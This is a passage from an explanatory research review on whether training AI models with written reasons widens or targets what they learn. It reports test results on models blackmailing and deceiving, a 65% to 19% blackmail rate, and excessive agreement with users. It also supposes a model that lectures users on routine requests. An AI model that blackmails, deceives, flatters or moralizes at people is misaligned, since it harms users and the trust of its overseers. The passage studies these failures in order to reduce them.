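| Similar dilemmas, proper actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, proper actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

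Adding ethical reasoning made far more difference than demonstrating the right action alone. A partial repeat with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference. But the added instructions also told the model to oppose deception and respect established rules, so the new transcripts may have conveyed different values as well as fuller reasons.

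The advice dataset performed as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of the model's conduct. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests lowered misconduct on those tests but not on audits of other situations. The largest set of these dilemmas also included ethical reasoning, so whether the improvement carried over depended on the kind of situation in the training data and not only on the reasons given.

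None of this was strictly training on critiques. The closest thing to a critique came during preparation of the advice dataset, when Claude reviewed each draft answer against the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and then rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. But they trained the model only on the rewritten answers, as in the older method of training on revisions.

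The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The researchers thought the stories were valuable partly because they can describe a character's reasons as well as its actions.

Anthropic's experience with this kind of training has been mixed. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment from a statement of research plans, not the result of a controlled experiment, but the team knows the models well. It suggests that the successes in *Teaching Claude Why* are not typical of all such training.

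Some training does generalize, however. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had worked on several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged fixes that suited only one of them. These methods were the best of many attempts, so a typical one would probably generalize less well.

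### Do reasons widen a lesson or aim it?

There is fairly good evidence that reasons can widen what a model learns. Besides the work on Claude, *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared training on correct labels alone with training on labels and written reasons. The labels improved performance on tasks the models had not trained on, and adding reasons improved it substantially more, especially for smaller models.

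The content of the reasons seems to matter too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) gave models worked examples with explanations, then swapped the explanations between examples. Performance usually fell, though in some settings the loss was small. Models consistently did worse with explanations from a different dataset than with faithful ones. But the explanations were in the models' context, so this doesn't show what a model would retain after training on mismatched ones.

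Evidence that reasons help a model recognize when a lesson doesn't apply is much weaker. A model that has learned to reason about ethics might refuse to blackmail anyone but also start lecturing users who ask for help with a routine complaint. The lecturing would not raise the rates of misconduct in the three tests. In C3PO, the model got better at applying feedback only where it fit because it was trained on examples where the feedback didn't apply, and the researchers did not compare feedback with and without a reason.

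The four requests at the start of this section could separate the two effects. Researchers could train one copy of a model on "Be briefer in emails to my boss" and another on the same feedback with the reason about the phone, then compare how often each copy shortens its answers:

| Effect of adding the reason | Text message to the boss | Contract terms for study | Birthday letter |
|---|---|---|---|
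| Widens the lesson without aiming it | Shortened more often | Shortened at least as often | May also be shortened more often |
| Narrows the lesson | No more often | Shortened less often | No more often |
| Aims it better | Shortened more often | Shortened less often | No more often |

The tests of the ethical reasoning training covered cases like the text message, where the situation is new but the same principle applies. C3PO tested requests more like the birthday letter. Neither tested a case like the contract terms, where the words of the feedback apply but the reason behind it doesn't. That case matters most for the comparison with EBL, because EBL's rules could keep applying after the facts that justified them had changed.

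Such an experiment would need a control with irrelevant reasons of the same length. It would also need a copy trained without reasons but with examples of where the feedback doesn't apply, to show whether those examples alone are enough. If reasons and such examples work best together, critics could provide both. The critique of the mistaken refund, for instance, could add that a customer who only asks about opening hours doesn't need to confirm an email address.
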